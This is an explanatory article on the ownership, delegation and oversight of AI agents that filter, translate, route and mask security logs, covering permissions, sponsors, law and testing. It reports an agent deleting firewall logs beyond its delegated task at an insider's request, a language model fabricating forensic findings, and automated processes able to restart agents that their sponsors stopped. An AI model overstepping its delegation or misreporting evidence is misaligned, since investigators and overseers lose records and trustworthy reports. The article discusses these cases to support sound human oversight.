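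The study provides even less information about ownership, because the authors put governance outside its scope. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers and then suggested inspecting the whole system. The paper says that analysts trusted it with more autonomy by then, but doesn't state who had authorised it to disconnect train equipment, or within what limits, which is the first thing investigators would ask in a real port.

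### Writing a standing delegation

A standing delegation answers that question in advance. It is the owner's permission for a system to act in a defined class of cases, within limits and until a set date. For an agent that thins out logs at the wholesaler, it might read as follows:

- **Scope:** The agent may thin records of successful outgoing connections from the office firewalls.
- **Limits:** It keeps at least one record in ten. It leaves alone any record that a detection rule uses, and it may not touch DNS, login or file-access records. It may not change its own permissions or pass this permission to another agent.
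- **Expiry:** The permission ends on 31 December unless the owner renews it in writing.
- **Revocation:** The permission ends at once if the vendor changes the model, if a source's daily count leaves its normal range, if an investigation of the office network begins, or if the owner leaves her post.

The scope has to be narrower than what the agent can technically do. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to every part of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the organisation had delegated updates and had never considered log deletion.

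Limits work best when they are enforced by software that the agent can't override. IMDA advises blocking an agent's access to a tool where possible, since an instruction in its prompt may fail. It also advises that an agent's authority should by default be non-transferable and last only for a set time or session. Finally, it advises that people shouldn't be able to authorise an agent to do more than they may do themselves. Under this last rule, the pipeline engineer couldn't authorise the agent to discard DNS logs, because the decision isn't his.

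An expiry date forces somebody to review the delegation, provided that renewal takes effort. If the delegation renews itself when the owner ignores a reminder, silence again counts as consent. *Control 2.26*, an entry in a catalogue of controls on GitHub, has a stricter rule for agents' access to company resources. It sets a maximum period, after which a person must actively approve the renewal and document the business reason.

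Revocation has to take effect without waiting for the owner, who may be asleep. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The company also has to choose what happens after a revocation. A containment agent can go back to asking an analyst, but if a filtering agent loses its permission, the pipeline should keep every record, which here could mean up to ten times as many firewall records as the day before. Without enough spare storage, engineers will be tempted to switch the filter back on before anyone has found the cause.

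In the file-server example, a rule like this would have ended the permission to thin out "low value" records as soon as the vendor's new model arrived. The analyst would then have had an unusually large bill and a stored record of every file read.

### Tying an agent to a person

Companies need a record of which person is responsible for each AI agent. Microsoft Entra, which manages accounts and permissions, can now give an agent its own identity. According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, each of these identities must have a human user as its sponsor from the time it is created. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes sponsors as accountable for an agent's purpose, its access reviews and decisions about its lifecycle, such as when to retire it.

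Microsoft uses "owner" for an agent's technical administrator, so the role it calls "sponsor" is closer to a decision owner. The owner role is optional, and a software account can fill it. Owners and sponsors can both disable an agent, but only owners can re-enable it. These rules appear to let an automated process restart an agent that its human sponsor has stopped. A company that relies on sponsors to stop agents should check who or what holds the owner role.

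The named sponsor can also be the wrong person. Simform, a technology company, says on its blog that the default sponsor is whoever created the agent, who may be a developer with no say over what evidence the company keeps. If a sponsor leaves, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager, according to *Control 2.26*. This prevents a gap in the register, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. Sponsors are assigned by agent and decision owners by kind of decision, so an agent that both filters and masks the wholesaler's logs has two decision owners, and its sponsor may be neither of them.

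Official guidance recommends assigning responsibility but mostly does not require naming an individual. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in policy and to assign responsibility for errors. They also want people, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. IMDA divides responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and advises tying an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last two options could leave an investigator with a chain of agents that ends at a department, so a SOC should require the chain to end at a person.

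NIST, the US standards institute, gives similar advice in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Organisations should document who is responsible for managing AI risks, executives should take responsibility for decisions about those risks, and someone should be responsible for switching off systems that don't perform as intended. NIST is stricter in its older *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which it wrote mainly for US federal agencies. Under that framework, a senior official called the authorizing official accepts the risk of operating a system and can't delegate that acceptance. This role is a close precedent for a decision owner.

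The joint guidance also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many SOCs may find this awkward, because security logs contain a lot of personal data and isolating the wrong server can stop a business. An owner who hands such work to an agent is going beyond what six national agencies currently advise, and should write down why.

### Who answers in law

Naming an owner within the company doesn't change who is legally responsible for the data. Login records and similar logs usually contain personal data, so in the EU the GDPR applies. Under Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with the data protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 also requires the controller to put suitable technical and organisational measures in place, and to review and update them where necessary.

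The controller is whoever determines why and how to process the data. For a SOC's logs that is normally the company, so an engineer or a sponsor doesn't become the controller by appearing in a table. A pipeline vendor or outside SOC provider that follows the company's instructions is usually a processor. It has duties of its own, and under Article 28(10) it counts as a controller if it starts determining the purposes and means itself, for example by using a customer's logs for its own ends. (EU law also tests how much a person really contributed to an automated decision, which bears more on approval than on ownership.)

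Two newer EU laws place duties on the management body, typically the board. Article 20 of NIS2, a directive on cyber security in sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires management bodies to approve their organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must ensure that these bodies can be held liable for infringements, but the form of liability varies between countries because NIS2 works through national laws. DORA, the regulation on digital resilience in finance, applies directly. Under Article 5, a financial firm's management body is ultimately responsible for managing the firm's IT risks and must set clear roles and responsibilities for everyone who works on IT.

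Neither law specifies who should own a log filter. DORA's duty to set clear roles comes closest, and a responsibility table is one way to meet it. But a board can't delegate its own duty to the head of security operations. So the table also needs to name the board member who takes over when a decision exceeds what an owner may accept, and that person should have to reply to the owner.

### Does a named owner become a scapegoat?

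A sceptic could say that naming an owner merely arranges for a middle manager to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, she argues, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to think that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

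A SOC dashboard can mislead in the same way if a green light shows only that the filter is running, but the night analyst takes it to mean that the right records are arriving. Elish's argument is a reason not to make that analyst the owner. The owner should be someone who can change the dashboard, the staffing or the filter, even if that person is further from the event.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias raises the problem that there may be no suitable person to name. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they could know and control what it would do. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concludes that neither can then fairly be held responsible for its actions, and he doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines.

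How far this applies to a SOC depends on how precisely an owner must predict what an agent will do. She can foresee that an agent told to cut volume will discard useful records unless something prevents it, even if she can't predict which DNS record it will discard on a given day, and she can put DNS logs out of its reach. So Matthias's argument is strong against a broad delegation but much weaker against a narrow one. If no candidate can foresee the kinds of harm a system might do, the company should narrow the delegation until someone can, or keep the decision with a person.

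Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and argues that they can be responsible because they are in command. On that view, the owner should be senior enough to refuse to deploy the system. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and imposing sanctions, and that some of these can make sense when others don't. That favours an owner who can explain what happened and get it put right. Tigard's reply is convincing about explanation and repair, but it helps less with punishment, where Elish's worry is strongest. A company can reasonably expect the owner to explain a failure she couldn't have foreseen, but it shouldn't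 discipline her for it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

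A company can test both tracking and tracing before it names an owner. Suppose the head of security operations wants to be able to reconstruct break-ins. If the filter keeps discarding a file server's records to meet a volume target after an investigation of that server begins, the system isn't tracking her reasons, and naming her as owner won't change that. To test tracing, the company could show her ten past cases and ask what the agent would do in each. If she gets most of them wrong, she needs training, or the delegation is too broad for anyone to own. A vendor's engineer might do better, but he doesn't answer for this company's investigations, so the company still needs someone on its own staff. The head of security operations should also be free to decline the role if the company won't give her the storage budget or the hours.

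## Filtering, translating and routing logs

An owner who can refuse a change also has to understand what it would do to her logs. AI can now propose changes to how the pipeline filters, translates and routes them. Mistakes in any of these steps tend to go unnoticed because the pipeline keeps running and the SIEM reports no error.

### Four ways to keep fewer records

A filter receives everything a source sends. To find savings, a model can check how often each type of record appears, which fields repeat, and which records no rule or search has used lately. Cribl claims this takes minutes instead of the weeks an engineer would need, which is plausible because software can count records quickly. But the counts describe past use, and the next investigation may need records that nobody has opened for a year.

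Suppose the model proposes to cut login records by 95%. There are four ways to do that:

- Dropping removes every record of a chosen type.
- Aggregation replaces many records with a summary, such as "40 failed logins on this account from this address between 02:05 and 02:09".
- Random sampling gives each record the same chance of survival, here 5%, whatever happens to the others.
- Sampling by host or session picks whole computers or whole sessions, keeps everything from those and discards the rest.

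The differences matter during an attack. Suppose a detection rule fires after ten failed logins within five minutes, and an intruder tries 40 wrong passwords on the payroll clerk's laptop in that time.

| Method | What reaches the SIEM | Does the rule fire? | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop failed logins | Nothing | Never | Any sign of the attempts |
| Aggregate every five minutes | One record with a count of 40 | Only if the rule adds up counts | The time and order of each attempt |
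| Keep a random 5% of records | Two records on average | About once in 48,000 such attacks | Most of the attempts |
| Keep everything from 5% of computers | All 40 records or none | In 5% of such attacks | Everything on the other computers |

Aggregation works best here, but only if someone rewrites the rule. An unchanged rule would count one record where there used to be 40, so it wouldn't trigger an alert.

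Sampling by session can work poorly for failed logins because each attempt may open and close its own session. A filter that keeps 5% of sessions would then keep roughly 5% of the attempts, as random sampling does. Grouping by account or source address avoids this. Sampling by host requires someone to choose the hosts. A fixed list leaves the same machines unwatched all year, while a list that changes every week leaves gaps in the history of any machine that an intruder uses for longer. Either list should probably always include the payroll server.

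### What survives a 5% sample

If the pipeline keeps each record with a probability of 0.05, it discards all of k records with a probability of 0.95^k. The probability that at least one survives is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% for one record, about 40% for 10 and about 64% for 20.

The sample is good enough for some questions. Suppose malware on a laptop looks up its controller's address once an hour. After a day there have been 24 lookups, and the chance that the SIEM holds at least one is about 71%. After a week it is almost certain. An investigator who only wants to know which laptops have the malware can work with the sample. Dating the infection is harder, because the first lookup kept is on average the twentieth, so the infection looks an average of 19 hours more recent than it is.

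Investigators more often need records of particular events, such as the login that let the intruder in, the copying of a file, and the transfer of that file out of the company. The probability that all three records survive is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

Sampling is just as bad for rules that count events. In the attack on the clerk's laptop, the rule needs ten records, but 40 real failures leave two on average, and the chance that ten or more survive is about 0.00002. The intruder would have to fail about 200 times in five minutes for the rule to fire in even half of such attacks. A sampler that keeps every twentieth record does no better, because 40 consecutive failures leave exactly two.

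The threshold can't be lowered in proportion, because 5% of ten failures is half a record. If the rule fires on a single failure that survives sampling, it catches about 87% of attacks with 40 failures. It also fires on 14% of employees who mistype a password three times, so if 500 people do that in a day, the analysts get about 71 false alerts. Raising the threshold to two surviving failures cuts the false alerts to about four, but the rule then catches only 60% of the attacks. A better solution is to have the pipeline count the failures before sampling and send the count to the SIEM.

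The losses can be detected. Windows numbers the records in each log consecutively, so gaps show that records are missing. Another sign is a counting rule that used to fire twice a week and has not fired for a month. Before approving a sample, the owner has to decide which questions investigators must still be able to answer, and about which machines, and check whether any rule counts the records that the filter would thin out.

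### Experiments on filtered and condensed logs

Removing detail from logs can make a detector's alarms more reliable but cause it to miss more problems. In *Anomaly Detection in High Performance Computers* (2019), researchers looked for failures in the system logs of a supercomputer called Taurus. When they filtered out frequent log entries, precision (the share of alarms that were real) improved, but recall (the share of failures detected) fell by 6%. The filter had removed some entries by mistake. Such a filter may work less well for security teams, because intruders often try to make their log entries look ordinary.

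A test on security data suggests that summaries lose a lot of detail. *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection* (2017) used logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. A model that processed individual log lines reached 80% recall by flagging 3% of the data for analysts. A model that worked from aggregates had to flag 55% to reach the same recall, about 18 times as much for analysts to read. The two models also used different methods, so aggregation may explain only part of the gap.

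Neither experiment tested random sampling or let an AI choose which records to discard, so a team can't use these figures to predict what it will lose by using its own filter.

Vendors' test results also need care. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) examined how test set-up affects a detector's score, using public logs that many researchers share. In one of these sets, most sessions repeat one of a few patterns. If the tester splits the sessions at random into training and test parts, the same patterns appear in both, which inflates the detector's score. So when a vendor claims that detection still works after a 95% cut in logs, the owner should ask whether the test logs came from a later period than the training logs.

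### Translating records into a common schema

Schema mapping means deciding which field in a product's records corresponds to which field in a common schema, and converting the values to fit. One such schema is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open standard that AWS, Splunk and IBM helped start and the Linux Foundation later adopted. According to *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OCSF defines classes of events, such as network activity and authentication, and gives each class a set of attributes. Each attribute is required, recommended or optional, because not every product can supply every detail.

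For example, a server might write "Failed password for mtan from 203.0.113.7 port 52144". In OCSF this becomes an authentication event whose status is failure, with 203.0.113.7 in the attribute src_endpoint.ip and 52144 in src_endpoint.port. A rule about failed logins can then read src_endpoint.ip for every product the company owns. But one wrong mapping also affects every rule that reads the attribute.

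Even a correct translation can remove evidence. Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Beyond Collection*, ran 50 known attacks on deliberately vulnerable Linux software. Each attack broke in, ran a command and connected back to the attacker. They recorded the raw data and translated it into OCSF and two rival schemas, Splunk's CIM and Elastic's ECS. With only the required fields, CIM kept 63% of the minor clues in the raw data, OCSF kept 58% and ECS kept 57%.

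They also looked for strong evidence of each stage, and the three schemas scored the same on this measure. The connection to the attacker was visible in 45 of the 50 attacks, the command in 38, and the break-in in only 13. All three stages were visible in ten attacks. Many of the web attacks were sent in the body of a POST request, which carries what a user types into a form. None of the schemas requires or recommends keeping the body, partly because it may contain private data. Break-ins through services other than the web were invisible in all ten cases, because the translated network logs summarise connections and leave out their contents.

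These attacks were not disguised, and most of them connected back through the same port, so real intruders might be harder to detect in the later stages. But a company can restore much of the missing evidence by filling in optional or custom fields. Many companies probably accept the required fields without realizing that they are choosing what evidence to keep. The owner should know that keeping only the required fields would usually let her team see that an intruder was inside but not how the intruder got in.

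### A proxy's address in the source field

Cribl mentions a mapping error that is easy to make and hard to see, in which the pipeline stores a proxy's address as the source of a connection. A proxy is a server that passes on other computers' traffic. Suppose the wholesaler's staff log in to a web portal through a proxy at 10.0.0.5. In each login record, the field "remote_addr" holds the proxy's address, because the proxy is the machine that connected to the portal, and "forwarded_for" holds the address of the employee's own device.

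An AI model proposes to map "remote_addr" to src_endpoint.ip. The name suggests a remote user, so the proposal looks sensible. Every record passes validation because the field contains a well-formed address, but validation can't show whose address it is.

The company's SIEM raises an alert when one source address produces ten failed logins in five minutes. On Monday at nine, 25 employees each mistype a password once. Because the mapping is wrong, the SIEM counts 25 failures from 10.0.0.5, the proxy's address, and raises an alert. With the right mapping, it would have counted one failure from each of 25 addresses and raised no alert. If a playbook automatically blocks the source address, it blocks the proxy, and nobody can log in.

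Without such a playbook, an analyst opens the alert and finds that the source is the company's own proxy. After the third Monday, an engineer adds an exception for 10.0.0.5, and the false alerts stop. But an intruder at 203.0.113.7 can then try 40 passwords through the portal without triggering the rule, because the SIEM records all 40 attempts as coming from the exempt address. Another rule that detects attempts on one account from many addresses can't fire either, since every attempt appears to come from the same address.

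The quickest way to find the error is to count the distinct values in each field before and after a new mapping. If the login records contained 1,900 source addresses last week and contain one today, the mapping is wrong. Errors in values are harder to spot. Cribl also warns that severity ratings can be translated on the wrong scale, which could happen if one product rates its worst alerts 1 and another rates them 10.

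Microsoft's own logs had a comparable problem in 2024. According to a Microsoft notice on Graphisoft's status page *Microsoft Incident* (2024), a configuration change made some logins with multi-factor authentication appear as "interrupted" from 19 June instead of showing their final result. The true result was still available in a separate authentication details field. Validation would have passed "interrupted" because it is a legitimate value. But a rule that checked only the main status for a successful login after many failures could have missed an intruder who got in.

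### How accurately language models translate logs

Language models can now write the translation themselves. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (Piet, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents Matryoshka, a tool that does this in three steps. First, a language model reads sample log lines and writes a pattern for each kind of line, marking which parts vary. It then describes the role of each varying part and uses those descriptions to give similar parts the same name, so that "src_ip" in one line doesn't become "source_address" in the next. Finally, for each varying part, the tool finds about 25 OCSF attributes with similar descriptions and asks the model which of them fit. It asks several times and keeps any answer that comes up in at least half of the runs.

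After that, only the finished patterns process live logs. This is fast, and it prevents an intruder from reaching the model with instructions hidden in a log line. It also gives a person a fixed set of patterns to check before the translation takes effect.

The researchers tested the tool on five kinds of logs from public bug reports, using up to ten typical analyst searches for each. Searches that used the tool's own field names had an average precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.95, so they found nearly everything they should have and little else. When the same searches used the OCSF attributes, precision fell to 0.66 and recall to 0.69. A simple text search did better, at 0.94 and 0.80. The accuracy of the OCSF mapping ranged from 0.76 for remote login records to 0.42 for Linux audit logs. So the model was good at working out a log's structure but much worse at matching each field to the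 right place in a standard with tens of thousands of attributes.

These scores may be too high, because the researchers made their answer key by correcting Matryoshka's own output. They also tested it on the same log lines from which it had built its patterns, so the scores don't show how it handles a format it hasn't seen. The researchers mostly used Gemini-1.5-Pro, which Google has since replaced several times, and current models would probably map fields better. But a company still couldn't tell from a better score on old logs whether its own proxy's address is in the right field.

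In a related task, Holeman and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4, to look for clues in the logs of their 50 attacks. They found so many errors and fabrications that they checked every report by hand. In one report, the model wrote that a network monitoring tool had recorded programs starting on the attacked computer. The researchers caught the error because they knew that such a tool can't observe this.

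The harm from a bad translation varies greatly. *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) tested detectors on logs processed by parsers, programs that split each line into parts. When parsing left normal and abnormal activity indistinguishable, accuracy was up to 90 percentage points lower than when it kept them distinguishable, but with one parser and one set of logs the drop was only about one point. A team can't tell in advance how much harm its own mapping will do.

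Nobody can or needs to check every attribute by hand. A company's detection rules may use only a few dozen fields, and the owner can require a detection engineer to confirm those against real records while accepting the AI's proposals for the rest. She should also decide whether the pipeline keeps the original record beside the translated one, which takes more storage but makes any mapping error repairable. An approval should cover only the format that the engineer checked. *The Great Telemetry Debate*, Pimpalkhare's blog post for the SIEM vendor Splunk, describes teams that had to rewrite their parsers every time a source changed. With AI the rewriting may take minutes, but somebody still has to check each new version.

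### When identity logs stop arriving

After translation, the pipeline compares each record's labels with a list of routing rules and sends the record to the SIEM, cheaper storage, an outside provider or several of these. AI can suggest moving a rarely searched source to cheaper storage, or write all the routing rules from a request in plain English.

Suppose the wholesaler's identity logs from Microsoft Entra are labelled "entra", and its list sends every record with that label to the SIEM and everything else to an archive. An AI model tidies up the labels and changes this one to "entra-id", but doesn't change the routing rule. From then on, every login record goes to the archive, where the detection rules don't run.

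The SIEM rule for failed logins still runs every five minutes, but the table it searches is empty, so it finds no attacks. The dashboard shows the rule as active, with no errors or alerts, just as it would on a quiet night. The team may not notice until an analyst searches for a particular employee's logins and finds none.

A check for missing records will find the problem sooner. In a company with 2,000 staff, somebody logs in successfully every few minutes of the working day, so half an hour without a successful login should raise an alarm. Partial losses are harder to spot because some records still arrive, so the team has to compare the SIEM's record count with the source's.

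The owner of routing (at the wholesaler, the chief information security officer) therefore has to decide where each source's logs go, how long a source may send no logs before someone investigates, and what happens to records that match no rule. Sending unmatched records to the SIEM costs more than archiving them, but a mistake then shows up in the bill within days.

According to Office 365 IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026), Microsoft introduced a coding error on 17 February 2025 that stopped some Entra login events from reaching Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that watches how employees use cloud services. The gap lasted nine months, covering events up to 17 November. Microsoft deployed a fix on 30 November and told affected customers on 16 March 2026. The events remained available in Entra, so investigators could still find them if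 their company had kept them long enough. But Defender's alerts and anomaly detection had worked from incomplete login data all that time. The article points out that anomaly detection learns what is normal from past data, so the gap may have distorted its results after the fix too.

### Microsoft's loss of security logs in September 2024

In the Defender case the records survived elsewhere, but in September 2024 Microsoft permanently lost some of its customers' logs. Microsoft explained how in its own review, and Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes the technical part at length.

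Microsoft's servers run a monitoring agent (an ordinary program, not an AI agent) that collects log records, stores them in a local cache and uploads them to a central logging platform. Microsoft changed the logging service to fix a problem with a limit. The change unexpectedly caused a deadlock when the service switched an agent to a new upload address, and then to another, while an upload was still under way. Parts of the uploading component waited for each other, and the agent gradually stopped uploading.

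The rest of the agent kept collecting records and writing them to its cache. If someone restarted the agent before the cache filled up, it uploaded what it had stored. Otherwise, it overwrote the oldest records, which nobody can recover.

The problem began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Two weeks later, its engineers began periodically restarting agents and servers, which only partly helped. The affected records included Entra logins and the data that Microsoft Sentinel, the company's SIEM, uses to raise alerts. Mitiga, a vendor of cloud security services, lists the dates for each product in *How missing logs impact cloud security*. For example, Azure Logic Apps had gaps from 8 to 20 September, and Entra, Sentinel and Azure Monitor had gaps from 5 September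 to 3 October.

A software fault caused the loss. No one at Microsoft chose to discard logs, and the review does not describe AI playing any part. Microsoft says it released the change gradually, under its safe deployment practices, but these failed to reveal the problem. A gradual release helps only if someone measures the right thing at each stage. Microsoft's notice to customers, quoted by Business Insider, which first reported the loss, said their services had stayed up throughout, so monitoring that checked only whether services were running would have found nothing wrong.

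An agent with a full cache has to drop some records, and this one was designed to drop the oldest. That is sensible if the aim is to stop an attack in progress, but an investigator tracing how an intruder got in needs the oldest records most. The review doesn't mention whether anyone had considered this trade-off for security logs.

Customers had few ways to notice the missing logs. For one product, Azure Trusted Signing, the gaps led Microsoft to charge too little, so an unusually small invoice was a clue. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back the change and informed every affected customer, but security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two that had lost data and had not been told. Mitiga advises customers to check their own SIEM for gaps whether or not Microsoft has contacted them. This is sound advice, although Mitiga sells log storage and so benefits from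 such worries.

A notice can also reach a company without reaching the people who need it. Microsoft later published a final review, but only a customer's Global Administrator or a designated "Privacy Reader" could open it, according to cloudscout.one's copy of the announcement, *MC903318* (2024). itelio's *A subset of Entra ID login events unavailable within Microsoft Defender* shows the same restriction on the notice about Defender. An administrator who manages accounts may not realise that an investigation from last autumn relied on the missing login records. The owner of the identity logs should have the Privacy Reader role or arrange to receive these notices from someone who has it.

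### Testing a change before release

Most of these errors would show up in tests that a security team can run itself, and vendors offer part of what it needs. Arora, who runs the pipeline software vendor Observo AI, recommends in *Automating While Keeping Humans in the Loop* that such software show the data before and after each proposed change, along with the difference, and let a person accept or reject it. He also suggests a 30-day trial, perhaps on DNS logs because they are numerous, that tracks the reduction in volume, the speed of searches and the time it takes to detect real attacks. The previews are useful, but the trial could easily mislead. The team in Cribl's story did not notice for six months that it needed its DNS logs, so its first month might have looked like a success by these measures.

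Suppose the AI at the wholesaler proposes to keep a random 5% of DNS records. The team can start by replaying past incidents. It passes the unfiltered records from an old investigation through the proposed filter and checks whether an investigator could still answer the original questions. Random sampling gives a different result each time, so the team should repeat the replay, say a hundred times. With the malware that made 24 lookups in a day, about 71 of the hundred runs would still show that the laptop had the malware, but only about five would contain the first lookup. The owner can judge those two numbers much more easily than "95% less volume". The team should use at least one incident that the AI had no access to when it designed the filter, just as a detector shouldn't be tested on its training data.

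Next, the team runs its existing detection rules on the full data and on the reduced data, and compares the alerts. *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection* (2007) used this method to measure how much hiding data harms detection. The study altered one field at a time in recorded network traffic and compared the alerts from Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program. The choice of field mattered more than the method of altering it, probably because most Snort rules read only one or two fields. The paper warned that the result depends on the set of rules, which is also true of a company's test. The team still needs the replay because this test can't reveal the loss of records that no rule reads, such as the successful file reads in the earlier example.

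A small test is also weak evidence that a filter preserves alerts. If the full data produces 20 alerts and all 20 also appear in the reduced data, the filter might still lose up to 14% of alerts in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level.

An engineer can check the whole path with test events. He tries ten times to log in to a test account with a wrong password, using a phone whose IP address he knows. He then looks in the SIEM to see whether the records arrived, how long they took, whether src_endpoint.ip contains the phone's address, and whether the rule fired. This would expose the wrong proxy mapping and the wrong route for Entra logs. If the pipeline keeps only 5% of events, he needs to send more than ten, because all ten could easily be dropped. If he sends 100, about five should arrive, and the chance that none do is 0.6%.

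The team should keep sending test events after the release, because a path that works today may fail later. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a case. In 2025 the researchers, who work for a monitoring vendor, found that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents didn't log certain administrative actions, including changes to how users share agents and log in to them. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but two of the four reported event types have since become unreliable again, so a single test in October might have missed the problem. Regular test events also help detect partial losses like the one in Defender. If a fault removes one login record in ten, 20 test logins a day have an 88% chance of revealing it on the first day, provided that the fault affects test accounts like any others.

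Tests will miss some errors, so the pipeline should also keep a temporary copy of every record as it arrived, before any filtering or translation. At 500 bytes a record, a company that receives 72 million records a day would need about 500 gigabytes to store two weeks of them. The company has to keep the copy for longer than the team typically takes to notice a mistake, and two weeks may not be long enough. However, the copy also contains personal data that the company may have reasons not to keep.

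In the last test, the team rehearses the rollback. It restores the old configuration, measures how long that takes and confirms that the SIEM can handle the full volume again. It then fills the gap from the full copy. Unrehearsed rollbacks tend to go wrong at this step. Records that were already in the SIEM may now appear twice, so a rule that needs ten failed logins could fire on five. Most rules also examine only the past few minutes, so they will miss restored records from last week unless the team reruns them over the whole gap.

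## Masking, keeping and sharing sensitive data

The full copy of the logs that lets a team repair a bad filter also contains all the personal data that entered the pipeline. A month of login records shows when a payroll clerk works and roughly where she is. Web logs may show that she looked up a clinic. Logs also pick up sensitive data by accident. Someone types a password into the user name box, and the server records a failed login for an account called "Winter2026!". An application copies a customer's email address into an error message. An engineer includes a database password in a command, and the audit log keeps the whole command.

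Logs that contain passwords, access keys or session tokens (codes that keep a browser logged in) are a security problem as well as a privacy one, because anyone who can search the logs may be able to use these credentials.

In *SDLog*, Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025) labelled 32,000 lines from 16 public sets of logs. In the median set, about a third of the message templates contained something sensitive, most often a network address, host name or port number. They also counted file paths and configuration details as sensitive, so the share with personal data is probably lower. But in the logs of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, nearly half of the templates contained user names.

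### How software finds personal data in free text

The pipeline can mask an IP address in a field called src_endpoint.ip without searching for it, but in free text, software has to find the address first. The oldest way is a regular expression, which describes the shape of a value, such as four groups of digits separated by dots. It's fast and anyone can inspect it, but a small mistake can stop it from working. Aghili and colleagues collected 41 such patterns from research papers and three large companies. The only one for MAC addresses, which identify network hardware, found none because it required the address to fill the whole line. After a small correction, it found all of them.

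The best patterns for IP addresses found 85% of them. User names have no fixed shape. The best pattern for them found 72%, but about two in three of the values it flagged were not user names.

A trained model also uses the surrounding words. In "Failed password for mtan from 203.0.113.7", the words "for" and "from" suggest that "mtan" is an account. Aghili and colleagues trained such a model, and after further training on 100 examples from the target logs, it found 99.5% of the sensitive values. However, the median log set had only 50 message templates, so the 100 examples may have covered most of what the model had to recognise. A company's own software can start writing a new kind of message after any update, which the earlier examples would not cover.

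A general language model can list the personal data in a text when an engineer asks it to, with no special training. This method is slower, and sometimes other software can't read the answer.

### How often detectors miss something

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared detectors on invented text, both tidy and messy, with the messy text full of typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a trained model, found 89% of the personal data in the tidy text and 78% in the messy text. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, found 92% and 79%. Presidio found every IP address in both, but Qwen2.5-3B missed 14% of those in the messy text. It also missed nearly half of the credit card numbers there, largely because it labelled them as social security numbers. A pipeline that masks both types would still have hidden the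 mislabelled numbers. However, the test counted a partial match as a success, even though half a name left unmasked can still identify someone.

Presidio did far worse elsewhere. *PIIBench* (2026), which combines ten public data sets and accepts only exact matches, puts its recall at 13%. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive data, against 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio's results therefore range from 7% to 89%, depending on the text and the scoring, so a vendor's accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well a tool will work on a particular company's logs.

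Detectors also flag too much. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's privacy filter on 100 invented samples. The filter found 63% of the personal data, and 62% of what it flagged was correct. Dates caused nearly half of the false alarms. Almost every log line contains a date, and an investigator can't reconstruct a break-in after a pipeline has masked the times.

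People disagree about what a detector should find. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give the example of a credit card number with only its last four digits showing, which is labelled in some data sets but not in others. The two, who work for Cisco and were testing their own detector, also relabelled a data set from NVIDIA. Of the texts they marked as containing an IP address, 29% had no such label before, nearly always because the address was part of a web address. Logs contain many web addresses, so the owner should ask whether her detector looks inside them.

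Of these tests, only the work by Aghili and colleagues used security logs. A company can run its own by planting invented names, card numbers and access keys in test records and counting how many the detector misses. If the detector catches all of 200 planted items, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Even a low miss rate can leave a secret exposed. Suppose a password appears in 100 records and the detector catches each copy 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that it misses at least one. But a detector that doesn't recognise a format will probably miss it every time. So when a password turns up in the logs, the team should change it and fix the program that logged it, as well as mask the copies.

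### What an investigator can still do afterwards

Once the software has found "mtan", the pipeline can treat it in several ways.

| Method | What the record then shows | What an investigator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the field | No user name | Count failed logins |
| Masking | "USER" | Count failed logins and see that each named an account |
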